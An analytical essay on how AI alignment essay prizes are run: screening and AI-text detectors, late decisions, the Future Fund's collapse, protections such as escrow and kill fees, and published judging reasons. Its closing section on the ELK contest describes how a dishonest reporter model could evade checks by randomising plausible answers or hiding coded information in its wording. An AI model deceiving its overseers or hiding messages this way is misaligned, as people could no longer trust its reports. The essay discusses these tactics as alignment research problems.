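This comparison would mean little if the judges had followed the votes. One entrant suspected that they might have, and asked. Smith answered that "blind, independent review" had dominated the selection, which leaves only a little room for other influences. The commenter may also have overstated what Open Philanthropy had promised. Its *Rules & FAQs* committed it to publishing every good-faith entry and replying to everyone who submitted, but did not explicitly promise a full reading. Still, somebody had to open each entry to decide whether it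 was in good faith, and Open Philanthropy planned to pay $200 for each one that was.

Skimming 150 essays for ten minutes each takes 25 hours. At 250 words a minute, a screener gets through half of a 5,000-word essay. That is enough to tell whether the essay addresses the question and makes sense, but not enough for an intern to judge an unfamiliar argument about AI, so a skim works best if the screener passes anything that might be good.

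The commenter also admitted to being much less likely to put effort into an essay that might go unread. The researcher in the earlier example would spend $4,000 of her time on an essay with a 5% chance of winning $100,000. If there is only a 60% chance that anyone reads it, her chance of winning falls to 3%, which is worth $3,000, so she should not enter. A researcher whose friends advise the fund doesn't have to allow for the risk of going unread. Screening by reputation or recommendation can therefore discourage researchers without such connections from entering.

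### Reputation and a second reader

The Corrigibility Research Fund supports work on AI systems that accept correction from people. It mainly gives grants, but it also plans to award over $100,000 in prizes this year. In *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications*, the fund's sole manager writes that knowing who the applicant is is often more informative than the application, because a person with a record of good alignment work is much less likely to be a fraud. The manager concedes that relying on reputation gives well-known people too much of the money and makes the field insular, and that supporting outsiders often does more good.

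The manager read all 100-plus applications, dismissed about three-quarters of them, and then had Anthropic's AI model Claude assess 93 as a check. The manager and Claude disagreed about whether an application was promising in 21% of cases. The manager reread these and usually changed the rating to match Claude's. Most of the changes were downgrades, but about 4% of applications went from "not promising" to "promising", or roughly four that a single quick reading would have missed.

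That is useful evidence that one screener isn't enough, although it doesn't prove that the second opinion was right. Claude had instructions based on the manager's views, and in some cases could see how the manager had already replied to the applicant. The manager also pointed out that labeling every application "Not Promising" would have matched the initial verdicts more often than Claude did. When nearly everything gets rejected, two screeners can agree most of the time and still disagree about which few applications are promising.

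### The Manifund Essay Prize

The best-documented complaint about screening comes from the Manifund Essay Prize of April 2026. Austin posted the terms on the EA Forum on 20 April, four days before the deadline. Essays had to be at least 500 words long, written that month and already online (Manifund, 2026). Austin was to be the judge, possibly with others he brought in, and the terms linked to some essays he admired. The rule on AI was "AI use permitted; disclosure required". The terms did not mention a minimum standard of quality or a public list of entries.

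One entrant's essay appeared on the public list on 24 April. In it, he argued that funders should use scouts and judge people by their work to find capable researchers whom the usual filters miss. The next morning the essay was gone. In a complaint on the EA Forum, he wrote that he had disclosed his use of AI, submitted on time and followed every published rule. He had emailed Austin on 25 April and 1 May and had received no answer. He believed that Manifund had removed only his essay, and he noted that it was the one "directly challenging" how funders select people. He wanted to know which rule he had broken.

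Austin replied in the thread that Manifund had received what it judged to be low-quality submissions written by language models, and had changed the list to show only essays above a certain quality bar. He said this was "not strictly a filter on LLM usage", though the two were correlated. He estimated that Manifund had hidden about half the entries. The entrant was mistaken in thinking that only his had disappeared, so little evidence remains that Manifund singled him out for his argument.

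The entrant then narrowed his objection to the rules, which he said had permitted AI use without mentioning a further quality filter, so people who honestly disclosed their use of AI "couldn't calibrate to a bar they couldn't see". He was not arguing that he should have won. He wrote that the argument and the framework were his own and that Claude had only helped with polish. He wanted to know why if Austin read the essay and still found it too weak. He also thought that someone with an active grant application on Manifund's site deserved better than weeks of silence and an answer only after he had complained in public.

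Austin declined, saying that he was not interested in giving feedback on "primarily AI-generated work" or in answering AI-generated comments, and that the detector Pangram had flagged the entrant's entire reply as AI-generated. He offered to read and respond to any questions the entrant wrote in his own words. He did not cite a Pangram result for the essay or say whether a detector had helped to sort the essays.

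Austin has a good case for hiding the essay, because any essay prize judges quality, and permission to use AI did not guarantee a favourable judgment or public display. The entrant also has a good case about notice, because an author who sees an essay appear on a list and then vanish will naturally think the organiser has disqualified it. Neither of them established whether the judge had read the essay in full, or whether a hidden essay could still win. Manifund could have answered both questions in one form email to everyone whose essay it had hidden.

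Manifund also applied its published rules more flexibly than its unpublished bar. It gave an honourable mention to an essay that arrived "way past the deadline", and Austin would have considered the essay for a higher prize if it had been on time. This did little harm because honourable mentions carried no money, but entrants who had kept to the rules and dropped off the list can't have been pleased.

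Prize organizers can easily publish a minimum standard for entries. For the Cause Exploration Prizes, Open Philanthropy defined a good-faith submission as one that addressed the prompt, was original and previously unpublished, engaged critically with the relevant academic literature and did not come from AI or other software. It expected at least 3,000 words. Entrants knew the standard before writing, though Open Philanthropy kept sole discretion over who met it and an entrant could still disagree with its decision.

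If entrants believe that disclosing AI use gets an essay hidden, some will conceal it, and the honest ones will be at a disadvantage. Organisers who ask for disclosure should explain how they will use the information.

### More AI-written entries

Austin wrote elsewhere on the forum that Manifund also uses Pangram to flag grant proposals on its site and make some less visible, because it receives so many low-quality AI submissions. Another organiser, the manager of the Corrigibility Research Fund, complained of applications full of impressive-sounding numbers and little insight, many of which resembled one another. Both accounts describe the problem without counting cases. Some evidence of a change over time comes from a literary contest, the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Scroll.in reported that a research scientist at Pangram, which sells AI detection and so has an interest in the subject,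 found no stories from before 2025 that appeared to be AI-written.

The Corrigibility Research Fund's manager counts obviously AI-written prose against an application, for reasons that have little to do with honesty. The applicant may not care much about the application, or may not be skilled enough to see how bad the AI's version is. But the applicant may also be a busy scientist or speak little English, and the manager regrets that the policy hurts brilliant outsiders who don't know how to write a convincing application. In one such case, a Chinese-speaking student's AI-written proposal put Austin off, but he gave the student a small grant after more conversation.

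### How often detectors are wrong

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the June 2026 versions of three AI-text detectors. It used 495 passages by 99 established writers, all written before ChatGPT was released, and 594 passages by three leading AI models. Half of the AI passages came from a simple prompt. For the other half, the researchers gave the model five samples of a real author's work and asked it to imitate the style.

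| Detector | Human passages flagged as AI | Simple AI passages missed | Imitations missed | Imitations of scientific writing missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | under 1% | 18% | 29% |

The last column probably matters most for alignment prizes, since many proposals resemble scientific papers. A detector will catch entrants who paste the contest question into a language model and submit the answer, but it will miss about a quarter of those who make the small effort to supply samples for the model to imitate. Those entrants may be the most determined to hide what they did.

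False accusations look rare, but by a standard statistical rule, zero errors in 495 passages is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3/495, or 0.6%. In a contest with 300 human-written entries, that would be about two people. The uncertainty is larger than this because Epoch AI chose only well-known writers and took five passages from each. The science writer Tim Requarth, in *What a Better AI Detector Doesn't Fix*, worries that mistakes may cluster in groups of writers that the validation studies did not look at. He concedes in *The Problem with AI Detector Companies* that Pangram is quite accurate on text written entirely by a major AI model. The essayist Freddie deBoer, in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, reports that Pangram labelled part of an old post of his as 100% AI-written, with high confidence, although he had written it himself.

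An AI-text detector gives each text a score, and the organiser sets the threshold above which a text counts as AI-written. Raising the threshold wrongly flags fewer human writers but lets more AI text through. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, recommend first deciding what share of human texts it is tolerable to flag wrongly, say 0.5%, and setting the threshold to match. In their test on 1,992 human passages and AI versions of them, Pangram was the only detector that could meet that limit and still catch nearly all the AI text.

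They also warn that acceptable uses of AI, such as correcting grammar, may be difficult to separate from having it write the whole piece. This distinction was central to the Manifund dispute, because the entrant claimed to have used Claude only for polish. Where the rules allow AI, a detector doesn't measure whether an essay is any good. The AI Philosophy Competition asked for essays written mainly by AI, so a perfect detector would have flagged the entries that followed the rules.

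The damage from an error depends on when the organiser runs the detector. Adam Mastroianni's blog contest received 68 entries, and he ran only the potential winners through Pangram (Experimental History, *Blog Jamboree 2026*, 2026). A false result could still have denied someone a prize, but he had already read the piece and liked it, so he had a reason to doubt the result.

Late checks also give the author a chance to answer. When readers accused several Commonwealth winners of using AI in May 2026, some posted Pangram reports that put the Caribbean regional winner's story at 100% AI-written. The writer insisted that the story was his own. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) reports that the publisher of *Granta*, which had printed the story, thought that perhaps nobody would ever know. Commonwealth Foundation's *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (2026) explains that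 the organisers examined drafts, time-stamped documents and notes, consulted the judges and concluded that the winners had not used AI. An organiser can do this for five winners, but it would be hard to do for hundreds of entries at the screening stage, where a wrongly flagged author may never learn of the accusation.

### A promise that someone will read each essay

FQxI, an institute that funds research on foundational questions in science, ran an essay competition in 2025 on how science could be different. FQxI (2025) promised that at least two expert readers of its choosing would read every eligible essay and rate it from 1 to 10. FQxI's members and other entrants could also rate essays, while members of the public could only comment and click "like". The essays with the highest ratings, and any others that the expert readers recommended, would go to a separate panel of expert judges.

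FQxI also withheld authors' names until it announced the winners, which made it harder to favour a well-known person. To become a finalist, an author had to rate three assigned essays by other entrants. This is an easy way to spread the work, but it gives entrants a reason to mark their rivals down. FQxI used the expert readers partly to get more than one fair assessment of each essay in case anyone manipulated the ratings. These readers could also recommend an essay that the voters had overlooked. The Future Fund's superforecasters could have done so only if somebody had already nominated the essay or voted for it.

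The promise covered only the essays that FQxI had accepted as eligible, so a strict eligibility check could still have removed an essay before any expert saw it. The final judges also read only the finalists. But an entrant whose essay FQxI had posted knew that two qualified people were supposed to read it, and if they hadn't, the entrant could have complained that FQxI had broken its rules. The Future Fund's entrants could not make that complaint, because Beckstead had told them from the start that their essays might go unread.

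## Late decisions, cancelled contests and unpaid prizes

Organisers of alignment prizes have mostly kept to the decision dates they announced, though several announced none. Payment has been less certain, because the Future Fund's contest collapsed after some entrants had spent weeks on their drafts.

### Promised and actual decision dates

| Contest | Entries closed | Results promised | Results published | Wait |
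|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, round 1 | 31 December 2017 | by 15 January 2018 | 15 January 2018 | 15 days |
| AI Alignment Prize, round 2 | 31 March 2018 | no date | 16 April 2018 | 16 days |
| ELK prize, first batch | 14 January 2022 | no date | before 15 February 2022 | about a month at most |
| AI Alignment Awards | 1 May 2023 | no date | 13 July 2023 | 73 days |
| AI Worldviews Contest | 31 May 2023 | winners chosen by about 31 August | 30 September 2023 | 122 days |
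| Manifund Essay Prize | 24 April 2026 | 25 April 2026 | by May 2026 | uncertain |

In the first round of the AI Alignment Prize, Mowshowitz and Slepnev promised to award the money by 15 January, and Mowshowitz and colleagues named the winners that day. According to the dates on LessWrong, they took about as long over the second round.

The Alignment Research Center judged its first 30 ELK proposals while the contest was still open. After the 15 February deadline, it said it would contact the winners among the later proposals and publish the results "sometime in the next month". It also wrote to at least one losing entrant, who mentioned the message in a comment and then described the idea publicly.

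AI Alignment Awards moved its deadline from 1 March to 1 May. The results came 73 days after the new deadline, so an entrant who had met the original one waited at least 134 days. The contest's website had said that the senior judges would work on a rolling basis, so an early entrant might reasonably have expected an early answer.

Open Philanthropy gave the most detailed timetable. Under its *AI Worldviews Contest Official Rules* (2023), the judges would choose the winners by about 31 August, and the winners would hear within five working days. Open Philanthropy probably kept to this timetable, since Good Ventures' *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023) gives August as the award date. Open Philanthropy then posted a notice that it had told all the winners and would name them publicly by the end of September. Schukraft named them on 30 September.

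In the rules, Open Philanthropy promised losing entrants much less. It would not acknowledge entries, and anyone who wanted written notice of the winners had to send an email or a stamped envelope. Entrants who saw the September notice could guess they had lost because nobody had written to them.

Manifund set itself the shortest deadline and may have missed it. Austin promised to name the winners the day after entries closed, but Manifund honoured a late essay, which it could hardly have done if it had finished judging by then. The results were out by the following month, when *Welcome to May*, a newsletter from the local group Effective Altruism SF, congratulated the winners.

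### Why judging takes months

Reading time explains only a small part of these waits. AI Alignment Awards received 118 entries with a limit of 500 words each, so one person reading 250 words a minute could finish all of them, at most 59,000 words, in about four hours. Some entrants attached long papers, but most of the 73 days must still have gone on other things. Open Philanthropy's judges had three months for 135 entries, which one person could read in about 45 hours if they averaged 5,000 words.

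Judges of alignment contests usually have other jobs, and an organiser with few alternatives has to wait until they are free. LessWrong's reference page on the AI Alignment Prize lists the demands on the organisers' time as one of two bottlenecks. In *Essays on Longtermism competition winners*, the organiser of a related contest thanked six "very busy" judges for making time. Three of them had scored the leading essays. When two essays tied, the organiser made them joint second instead of asking for another round of judging, reasoning that rejudging would have been worth the same to the two authors on average.

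Several rounds of judging add to the delay, because the slowest judge in each round holds up the next. Then the organiser has to check that it can legally pay the winners. Open Philanthropy gave each potential winner ten working days to reply and could ask for an address, a taxpayer number and signed declarations. If somebody turned out to be ineligible, it could offer the prize to another entrant, and could try up to five people in this way. An organiser that published the names before these checks might have to withdraw one, which is a good reason to tell winners privately first.

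### What waiting costs an entrant

The delay itself costs little in interest. At 5% a year, waiting four months for a $50,000 prize costs the winner about $830. An entrant with a 10% chance of winning loses about $83 on average.

Uncertainty about what to do next can do much more harm. Suppose a researcher would spend the autumn developing her essay if she won $37,500, but would otherwise take a teaching contract that she must accept by 1 August. If the judges decide in July, she can choose knowing the result, but if they decide in September, she has to turn down the contract without knowing whether she has won, or take it and perhaps abandon the research the judges wanted to encourage. A firm date in September would still help her more than no date, since she could ask the university for a later start or apply for a grant in the meantime.

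Waiting for a decision can also delay the work itself. John Maxwell, a first-round winner of the AI Alignment Prize, asked whether he could keep improving his entry after the deadline. An organiser asked him for a frozen copy, out of fairness to the other contestants. Maxwell left the public version unchanged until the judging was over and then revised it. He waited only two weeks, but under Open Philanthropy's timetable he would have waited three or four months.

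An ELK entrant faced a similar problem with publication, and asked in a comment under the Alignment Research Center announcement whether posting a proposal immediately would affect its eligibility. The entrant thought publishing it then would be better for science because others could discuss the idea, but that the organisers might prefer to wait.

Few entrants have complained publicly about late decisions in alignment prizes, and complaints about changed rules, hidden essays and silence are more common. The Manifund entrant, for example, objected to weeks of silence about his hidden essay, not to a late result. Entrants may still be unhappy about delays, since those who hope to win have a reason to keep quiet before the decision and less reason to care about the delay afterwards. Delay probably does more harm in grantmaking, where an applicant may be unable to start work or pay rent until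 the funder decides.

### The collapse of the Future Fund's contest

Beckstead announced the Future Fund's contest on 23 September 2022, with a deadline of 23 December. He promised three prizes of $50,000 for informative analyses and $15,000 each for the next three to ten contributions. The minimum was therefore six prizes worth $195,000 in total (3 × $50,000 + 3 × $15,000), although the fund could award fewer of these if entrants won some of the larger prizes.

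Beckstead gave no date for the results and said only that winners would learn of them in a future blog post. Entrants had to agree that FTX Philanthropy and its affiliates would not be liable to them for any damages connected with the contest or its prizes.

In November, about seven weeks after the launch, the fund's whole team resigned and FTX filed for bankruptcy. Beckstead added a note to the top of the announcement, writing in a personal capacity because he no longer worked there. He thought it "very unlikely that these prizes will be paid out" and said he was very sad about the disruption to participants.

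At the time of the collapse, one entrant on the EA Forum had spent a couple of weeks researching arguments about AI risk from first principles and had planned another five weeks of research and writing. The entrant asked how likely it was that another funder would step in, "so that I can plan accordingly". Somebody set up a prediction market on whether one would.

Another person who had spent a lot of time on a draft proposed a new pool of $1 million: $250,000, $150,000 and $100,000 for the top three essays, and $50,000 for each of ten honourable mentions. They thought that few people had ever had a realistic chance of winning the $1.5 million prizes, so offering more prizes of smaller value would be a better incentive. A fixed total would also be easier for a new funder to budget for.

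### Whether entrants had a special claim

A commenter asked whether anyone would still evaluate the essays and suggested that others help complete the contest, perhaps with smaller prizes. The commenter had already asked Holden Karnofsky whether Open Philanthropy would do it. The commenter argued that the answers mattered a great deal for how effective altruists spent their money, especially if the leading funders still underestimated the risk from AI.

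A second commenter asked why the prize was more important than the Future Fund's other obligations. This commenter thought that many other projects the fund had made commitments to had equal or greater merit, and that any remaining money should be distributed through an open and fair process to everyone the fund owed. The commenter added that the question was moot if no money remained. Someone else doubted that funders needed as much persuading as the first commenter thought. In a survey the year before, three of four Open Philanthropy staff members had put the chance that misaligned AI would drastically reduce the value of the future at 35% or higher.

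Another commenter made the best argument for the entrants, which was that withdrawing a grant before someone starts work is unfair, but refusing to pay for completed work is worse and does more damage to future incentives. The commenter admitted it was unclear how this applied to a prize. Still, if the contest had led people to do more work, cancelling it meant they would not be paid for that work. A funder might be able to honour the work in some way without paying the full prizes.

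This argument supports a modest payment for finished essays better than it supports restoring the original prizes. A person with a written promise of a $50,000 grant knows how much the fund owes, whereas an entrant had only a chance of winning, which no judge had assessed. If the contest had drawn 135 entries, as its successor did, the guaranteed minimum would have come to about $1,440 per entry. Some grantees had also spent money or left jobs because of a promise, so completed work alone doesn't give every entrant a stronger claim than every grantee.

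### Open Philanthropy's replacement

On 21 November, ten days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, Open Philanthropy announced that it would run its own contest in early 2023 (Open Philanthropy, 2022). It wanted to reduce the uncertainty around the old contest and save some of the value of the work before it was lost. It stressed that this was a new contest, with a smaller prize pool, different judges and a different way of defining a winning entry. It could not yet say how much it would pay or when entries would be due.

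In an update, Open Philanthropy made work posted after 23 September 2022 eligible and told researchers they could publish before the formal launch. But it did not announce the prize amounts until March, so for three and a half months entrants had to decide whether to continue without knowing what they could win.

Schukraft and Favaloro then published terms that differed from the Future Fund's in several ways.

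| | Future Fund | Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 23 December 2022 | 31 May 2023 |
| Smallest planned total | $195,000 | $225,000 |
| Largest single prize | $1.5 million | $50,000 |
| Smallest prize | $15,000 | $25,000 |
| Questions | three | two |
| Judges | the fund, with superforecasters as a check | Open Philanthropy employees and contractors |
| Entrants under 18 | eligible with parental consent | not eligible |

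The replacement offered $30,000 more in total than the minimum the Future Fund had guaranteed, but less than the Future Fund might have paid. Someone who had hoped to write one of the six most useful essays therefore lost little except time. Someone who had hoped to win $1.5 million with a radical argument lost almost all of the possible reward, and someone who had aimed to write the standard reference on a question lost the chance of a separate $200,000 prize.

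Schukraft and Favaloro excluded residents and nationals of Quebec and Puerto Rico from the new contest, along with people based in countries under US sanctions, including Russia and Venezuela. Beckstead had made winners responsible for finding out whether they could legally accept the money. The exclusions may have sound legal reasons, but they meant that someone with a finished, suitable essay could be left with no contest to enter.

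Each essay now had to address one question, so entrants who had covered both the arrival of AGI and the danger from it had to choose one or split their essay. The change of judges may also have affected which subjects did well. Ted Sanders, who had written about when AGI would arrive, counted five of the six winning essays as about risk. He had expected three winners on each question, but conceded that the rules had perhaps never promised this. He said he would have liked to know the judges' interests beforehand. The Future Fund had asked two questions about timing and one about risk, so authors who chose their subject for that contest were more likely to have written about timing.

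The longer timetable helped people who hadn't finished their entries. One commenter welcomed the extra time as soon as Open Philanthropy announced the new contest. People who were ready by the Future Fund's deadline of 23 December waited just over nine months after that date for the public results.

Open Philanthropy paid six winning entries. It did not pay anyone for work on the old contest itself, and people who gave up in November or whose essays no longer fitted received nothing. The replacement contest gave everyone else another chance to win and to have their essay read. Having a reader can matter a good deal. An entrant in the *Essays on Longtermism* competition said the promise that its influential judges would read the essay was a much stronger incentive to write and improve it.

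### How cancellation changes the decision to enter

An entrant who cares only about money should enter if the average payment is at least the cost of the work. If the work costs $5,000 and the prize is $50,000, she needs a 10% chance of winning to break even, because 0.10 × $50,000 = $5,000.

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the funder cancels the contest after she has finished. She can win only in the other 80% of cases, so her chance of winning a completed contest has to be 12.5%: 0.80 × 0.125 × $50,000 = $5,000. More generally:

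required chance of winning = cost of the work ÷ (prize × chance that the contest is completed)

At a 50% risk of cancellation, she would need a 20% chance of winning. A 20% risk of cancellation would be high for a solvent funder that has already set the money aside. One collapse among a handful of contests is too little evidence to estimate the usual rate.

A funder in trouble can also save entrants a lot by warning them early, even if it cannot pay them. The entrant who had spent two weeks on a seven-week plan could stop in November and save the other five weeks. If she faces the same 20% risk of cancellation but would learn of it after two weeks, she spends only about $1,430 if the contest is cancelled. Her average cost falls to about $4,290, and the chance of winning she needs falls to 10.7%.

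Scott Alexander gave such a warning to grant recipients in *ACX Grants Results*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He told them that some of his funders might reduce their contributions at the last minute, and that he might then have to cut the grants. He put the chance of this at less than 5% and promised to try to make up any loss. Contest organisers could publish a similar estimate with the prize amounts, although a funder that is hiding its problems won't give an honest number.

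### Safeguards against non-payment

#### Money in escrow

In an escrow arrangement, the funder gives the prize money to an independent third party, who releases it when the judges choose the winners. This deals with what went wrong at the Future Fund, if the funder transfers the money before it gets into financial trouble and can't take it back. Even then, the creditors of a bankrupt company may try to recover money it gave away shortly before the bankruptcy.

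Escrow suits a fixed pool better than a large prize that might never be awarded. Covering just two prizes of $1.5 million would have tied up $3 million of the Future Fund's money for months. The fund could reasonably have put only its guaranteed prizes, worth $195,000, in escrow and told entrants that it would pay the larger ones only if it still existed.

A grant to a separate organiser can give some of the same protection. Open Philanthropy supported the AI Alignment Awards contest on the shutdown problem with a grant of $75,000 over 18 months. If the funder pays such a grant at the start, any difficulties it has later are less likely to affect the prizes, but entrants then have to trust the organiser to keep the money for them.

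#### A guaranteed minimum award

The Future Fund guaranteed a minimum payout, which protected entrants if the judges decided that nothing was good enough, but not if the funder had no money.

That is still useful protection. If there is a 20% chance that the judges will withhold the prize, the entrant needs a 12.5% chance of winning when they do award it, the same as with a 20% risk of cancellation. Mowshowitz and Slepnev promised at least one winner and at least $2,500 for first place in their first round. For the second, they promised a pool of at least $10,000 and a first prize of at least $5,000. The original AI Alignment Awards rules guaranteed at least three final prizes of $5,000 or more in each of the two contests, for a total of at least $30,000.

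These guarantees favour people who already expect to do well. A smaller payment for every serious entry, such as the $200 that Open Philanthropy offered in its Cause Exploration Prizes, would reach more people. With a 20% risk of cancellation and no payment if the contest is cancelled, $200 would reduce the chance of winning our entrant needs from 12.5% to about 12.1%. It would compensate for a much larger share of the work of someone who had spent one evening on an essay, so it might attract many quick entries.

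#### A named backup funder

Open Philanthropy acted as a backup for the Future Fund, but nobody could have relied on that in September. If it had agreed to the role beforehand, entrants would have known in November whether to continue and on what terms. The agreement would need to cover the questions, the judges and the minimum prizes. Otherwise the backup funder could honour it and still run a contest that many of the essays didn't fit.

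The backup funder should also have a different source of money from the original funder, because two foundations that depend on the same company or cryptocurrency may fail together. Even financially independent funders can be reluctant to commit, because promising to cover another funder's contest means setting aside money they could spend on their own projects.

Open Philanthropy made a weaker commitment. Its rules allowed it to end the contest at any time and for any reason, but it said that if it did so before choosing winners, it would post a notice and "make alternate arrangements to award the prizes". If something compromised the contest, it could also choose winners from the eligible entries received before the problem. These terms were better for entrants than the Future Fund's. But Open Philanthropy didn't name anyone who would pay if it could not, and any affiliate that helped fund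 the prizes, such as the foundation Good Ventures, had no obligation to entrants under the rules.

#### A kill fee

When a magazine decides not to publish an article it commissioned, it sometimes pays the writer a kill fee, which is part of the agreed price. A contest could similarly promise a fixed sum to everyone who submitted a serious entry before the contest was cancelled.

With a 20% risk of cancellation, a $1,000 cancellation fee is worth $200 on average to our entrant and lowers the chance of winning she needs to break even from 12.5% to 12%. A $5,000 fee would cover her whole cost and bring that chance back to 10%. Few organisers could afford to pay every entrant that much. Even $500 for each of 135 entrants would cost $67,500, or 30% of Open Philanthropy's prize pool.

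A fee for submitted entries would also have excluded the person who was two weeks into a seven-week project when FTX collapsed. Paying for drafts would help, but the organiser would need evidence that a draft existed before the cancellation, such as a registered outline or a dated document. The funder would also need to set aside the money for a kill fee at the start, or the fee could go unpaid like the prize.

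#### Selling a share of a possible prize

For Open Philanthropy's contest, Manifund let authors sell shares in their possible winnings as "impact certificates", which it compared to equity in a charitable project. An author who sold 20% would receive cash immediately, and the buyers would get 20% of any prize. If the author won nothing, the buyers would lose their money. The sale could also protect the author if the contest were cancelled, as long as the buyers had no right to a refund.

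Open Philanthropy's rules prohibited winners from transferring a prize without its permission. Manifund reported that Open Philanthropy had given authors permission to sell a share of their future earnings.

Manifund gave the example of an author with a 5% chance at each of the three prize levels. The average winnings would be 0.05 × ($50,000 + $37,500 + $25,000) = $5,625, so Manifund advised valuing the whole certificate at around $5,000 and no higher than $5,625. At $5,000, selling a fifth would bring in $1,000. If the author's time had cost $5,000, the sale would reduce the largest possible loss to $4,000, but the author would also give up a fifth of any prize. A sale at a fair price reduces the author's risk but doesn't increase their average profit.

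Manifund also offered everyone who submitted a good-faith entry $50 for a 5% share, which valued the whole certificate at $1,000. In Manifund's example, the author's 5% share was worth about $280. Open Philanthropy's pool came to about $1,670 per entry, so 5% of an average entry was worth about $83. The offer therefore benefited weak entrants most and gave strong ones reason to look for another buyer.

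Certificates did little for entrants with unfinished work. Authors could list an essay they had not yet written and see whether anyone wanted to invest, but Manifund asked them to accept an offer only once they were confident of submitting. An entrant still drafting when a contest collapsed might therefore have sold nothing. Investors would also have to assess the essay before the judges did, which is hardest when the author is unknown and the argument is unusual.

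#### Judging in batches

ARC reduced the risk in a simpler way by deciding on some entries early. It gave $11,000 to four people for existing proposals when it opened the contest, then $70,000 to eight people for proposals it had received before 14 January. By the final deadline, it had already awarded more than a quarter of the eventual $274,000 total. If its funding had failed in February, fewer people would have been waiting for a decision. Early decisions also encouraged further work. One winner, who had been on LessWrong for about a month, wrote that the award was an incentive to try harder at the problem.

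Deciding on entries as they arrive works best when each entry has to meet a standard, as in the ELK contest, because the judges don't need to compare it with later entries. The Future Fund could have handled its prizes for changing Beckstead's probabilities this way, by paying the first author who changed them enough. But it could not have awarded $50,000 to the three most informative essays until it had seen all the entries, unless it had split the contest into rounds with separate prizes.

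## Publishing the judges' reasons

Even if an organiser announces the winners on time and pays them all, the losers may not know why they lost. Published reasons can help, but some forms help much more than others. The table shows what an organiser might publish after rejecting the student in the earlier example, who proposed a way to train an AI system to accept being switched off.

| Form | Example | What the student can learn |
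|---|---|---|
| Names of the winners | "First prize: A. Lee" | That the proposal lost |
| A sentence on each winner | "Lee's test for hidden goals is cheap to run" | One thing the judges like |
| Near misses | "We nearly gave a prize to the off-switch proposal" | That it may be worth revising |
| Objections to a class of entries | "Eleven entries rewarded the system for accepting shutdown, which also gives it a reason to cause one" | What is wrong with the idea, if the objection fits |
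| Each judge's scores or comments | "Judge B: 8 for clarity, 3 for originality" | What cost marks, and with which judge |

### Names and citations

The Alignment Research Center judged 30 proposals from 25 people for its first ELK announcement, which did little more than name the eight winners and the amount each would receive. The center promised to summarise the proposals and the objections to them after the final deadline. Until then, the other 17 people could learn from the announcement only that they had lost, although they still had time to submit another proposal.

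Mowshowitz and colleagues wrote a sentence or two about each of the six winners in the first round of the AI Alignment Prize. They praised Scott Garrabrant, who won first prize, for a new way of breaking down the familiar problem of what goes wrong when someone optimises for a stand-in instead of the real goal. They liked Caspar Oesterheld's work on decision theory because its approach was new and led to interesting results. The citation for John Maxwell was probably the most useful to entrants who lost. The judges gave him a prize but said they did not endorse his overall proposal, so anyone who had lost with a flawed proposal could infer that the flaw alone need not have ruled it out.

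Even a winner could not learn much about the judges' taste from a one-line comment. Garrabrant was considering four posts for the second round, and he ranked them in the reverse order of LessWrong readers' votes. He asked the judges to choose, and they accepted all four.

Manifund's 2026 results post has a longer note on each of its twelve winners. Austin quoted passages from the essays and explained what he had taken from them. Manifund gave first place in the forecasting category to Mohamed Elrashid, who, "in contrast to many other submissions", had gone beyond describing the problem and explored plausible solutions. Entrants who had only described the problem could learn from this what their essays lacked. Austin also gave an honourable mention to Marcus Abramovitch's argument that funders should stop paying for forecasting. He disagreed with it but liked the discussion it had started.

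One of these notes disclosed a connection between Austin and a winner. Itsi Weinstock won first place in the San Francisco category for urging people who work on animal welfare to move to the city. Austin wrote that his own organisations were setting up an animal welfare hub and a fund, and that Weinstock was playing a large part in both. Readers can take this into account, which they couldn't have done if Austin had published only the winners' names, though it doesn't show that the connection affected the result.

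### Near misses

In 2022 a contest for criticism of effective altruism drew 341 entries, of which about 60 reached the final stage and 31 won prizes. The organisers did not publish the full list of finalists because they had not checked the essays well enough to recommend them, but they encouraged panelists to name personal favourites in the comments.

One panelist wrote a paragraph on each of four essays that had missed a prize, but asked readers to give this list less weight than the honourable mentions because the judges had endorsed these essays less strongly. Another panelist, who had read 170 entries, also singled out one of the four, which had fallen just below the threshold, and thought it should have won a prize. Its author could reasonably conclude that the essay needed only small improvements, or that it might have won with different judges.

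Another of the four essays argued that effective altruists had failed to recognise the conflicts of interest that came with relying on money from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. The panelist had hesitated to include it and did not agree with all of its claims. FTX went bankrupt that November. The essay had not predicted this, but its subject turned out to matter a great deal. The near-miss list had given readers a reason to look at an essay that the panel as a whole had passed over.

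The other 300 or so entrants learned nothing from these comments. They couldn't even conclude that their essays had been further from a prize than the listed ones, because the first panelist said the list was incomplete.

### Objections to whole classes of entry

An organiser can explain many rejections at once if the entries share a fault, as ARC did at the end of the ELK contest. Entrants had to find a method for training an honest "reporter", a model that answers questions about what another AI system knows. In the contest's standard example, that system guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. If a thief steals the diamond and hacks the camera, an honest reporter would reveal the theft, while a dishonest one would give the answer that a person watching the false footage would believe.

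The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) sorts about 90% of the 197 proposals into families and gives at least one objection to each. For example, some entrants wanted to reward reporters whose answers changed with the true state of the world. They expected this to put a dishonest reporter at a disadvantage, because it would give the same answers whenever the footage looked the same. ARC objected that a dishonest reporter could vary its answers by choosing at random among stories that fitted the footage. ARC had already listed this counterexample, so it gave the best of these proposals only an honourable mention.

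Other entrants suggested rewarding a reporter if its answers helped another AI system do some task. In the simplest version, the reporter could cheat by passing coded information through its choice of words. Proposals that failed this way also earned only an honourable mention, worth $1,000. Some entrants prevented this by stripping out variations in wording and requiring the answers to be consistent with one another. To defeat these proposals, ARC had to make the further assumption that the reporter could hide its code in details that the questions barely constrained, such as events on the dark side of the moon. ARC gave each of these proposals a full prize of at least $5,000. Entrants could therefore see why two similar ideas had earned different amounts.

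The explanation also gave entrants something specific to question. One had proposed training many reporters and then looking for the honest ones. The entrant reasoned that honest reporters would be rare, so any that behaved unlike the rest were more likely to be honest. In the comments, the entrant asked whether any proposals of this type had been good. Someone replied that there are enormously many ways to be dishonest, each more likely to arise than honesty, so an unusual reporter would probably be dishonest in an unusual way. The entrant thought it over and agreed that the idea was a dead end.

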